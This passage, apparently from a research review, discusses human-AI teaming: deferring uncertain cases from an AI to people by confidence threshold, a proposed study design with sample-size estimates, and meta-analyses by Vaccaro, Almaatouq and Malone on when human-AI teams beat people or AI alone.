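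The two experiments also differed in what people knew about the AI's uncertainty. The first-round fact-checkers worked alone through the full range of sentences, and the researchers later calculated the effect of assigning them the uncertain ones. Nobody told the fact-checkers when an AI was uncertain about a sentence, so this could not have influenced their answers. The clinicians knew which conditions the AI had declined to assess. Jain and colleagues therefore show how much dividing the work can help if deferral doesn't change people's behaviour, while Jabbour and colleagues give a reason to think that deferral may change it.

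A study combining the two would need a language model whose own confidence determines which cases go to people, with a threshold chosen on a separate set of cases. Deferral gives the person a harder mix of cases and also reveals that the AI was unsure of them, so the study would have to separate the effects of these two changes. Researchers could give some participants the full range of cases and others only the uncertain ones, and tell half of each group which cases the AI had declined. Another group could see the AI's quotations without its verdict.

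The study should count missed problems and false alarms separately, and run long enough for participants to gain practice. It would also have to be large. An 80% chance of detecting a rise in missed diagnoses from 39% to 46% requires about 780 judgments per group on patients who have the condition, and more if each clinician makes several. By a rough count, Jabbour and colleagues had 250 such judgments without AI and 250 with hidden predictions, which may be why the rise in missed diagnoses was not significant.

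### How human-AI teams usually perform

Jain and colleagues' result is unusual. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. They measured each difference with Hedges' g, the gap between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a correction for small samples. Teams of people and AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than people or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). If test scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of −0.23 means the team scored 2.3 points below its better member.

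Teams of people and AI did better than either member alone when people were better at the task (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). In one of the experiments, people identified birds with 81% accuracy, the AI with 73% and the team with 90%. With the same AI set-up, people detected fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy, the AI with 73% and the team with 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

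This helps to explain why dividing the work by confidence succeeded. Across all the sentences, the AI rated better than people did, even when they had its help. But people were better on the sentences that fell below the confidence threshold, and under the divided approach they rated only those.

In the 2024 analysis, showing the AI's confidence did not significantly change team performance. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so the analysis contains little evidence about other arrangements. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to people and AI in advance. Their average effect was positive (g = 0.22) but not significantly different from zero.

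Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the earlier analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the results. By October 2026, the new analysis covered 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier one. Human-AI teams again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 54 experiments, because most studies didn't include a test of the AI alone, and it shrinks to −0.20 without the outliers.

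Teams did better in the newer analysis when people and AI handled different parts of the work. The researchers treat this finding as something to test in future experiments, because they tested many features without correcting for the number of tests, and studies that divided the work may have differed in other ways. The finding also covers any division of labour, such as having the AI draft a text that a person then edits, so it only indirectly supports dividing cases by the AI's confidence.
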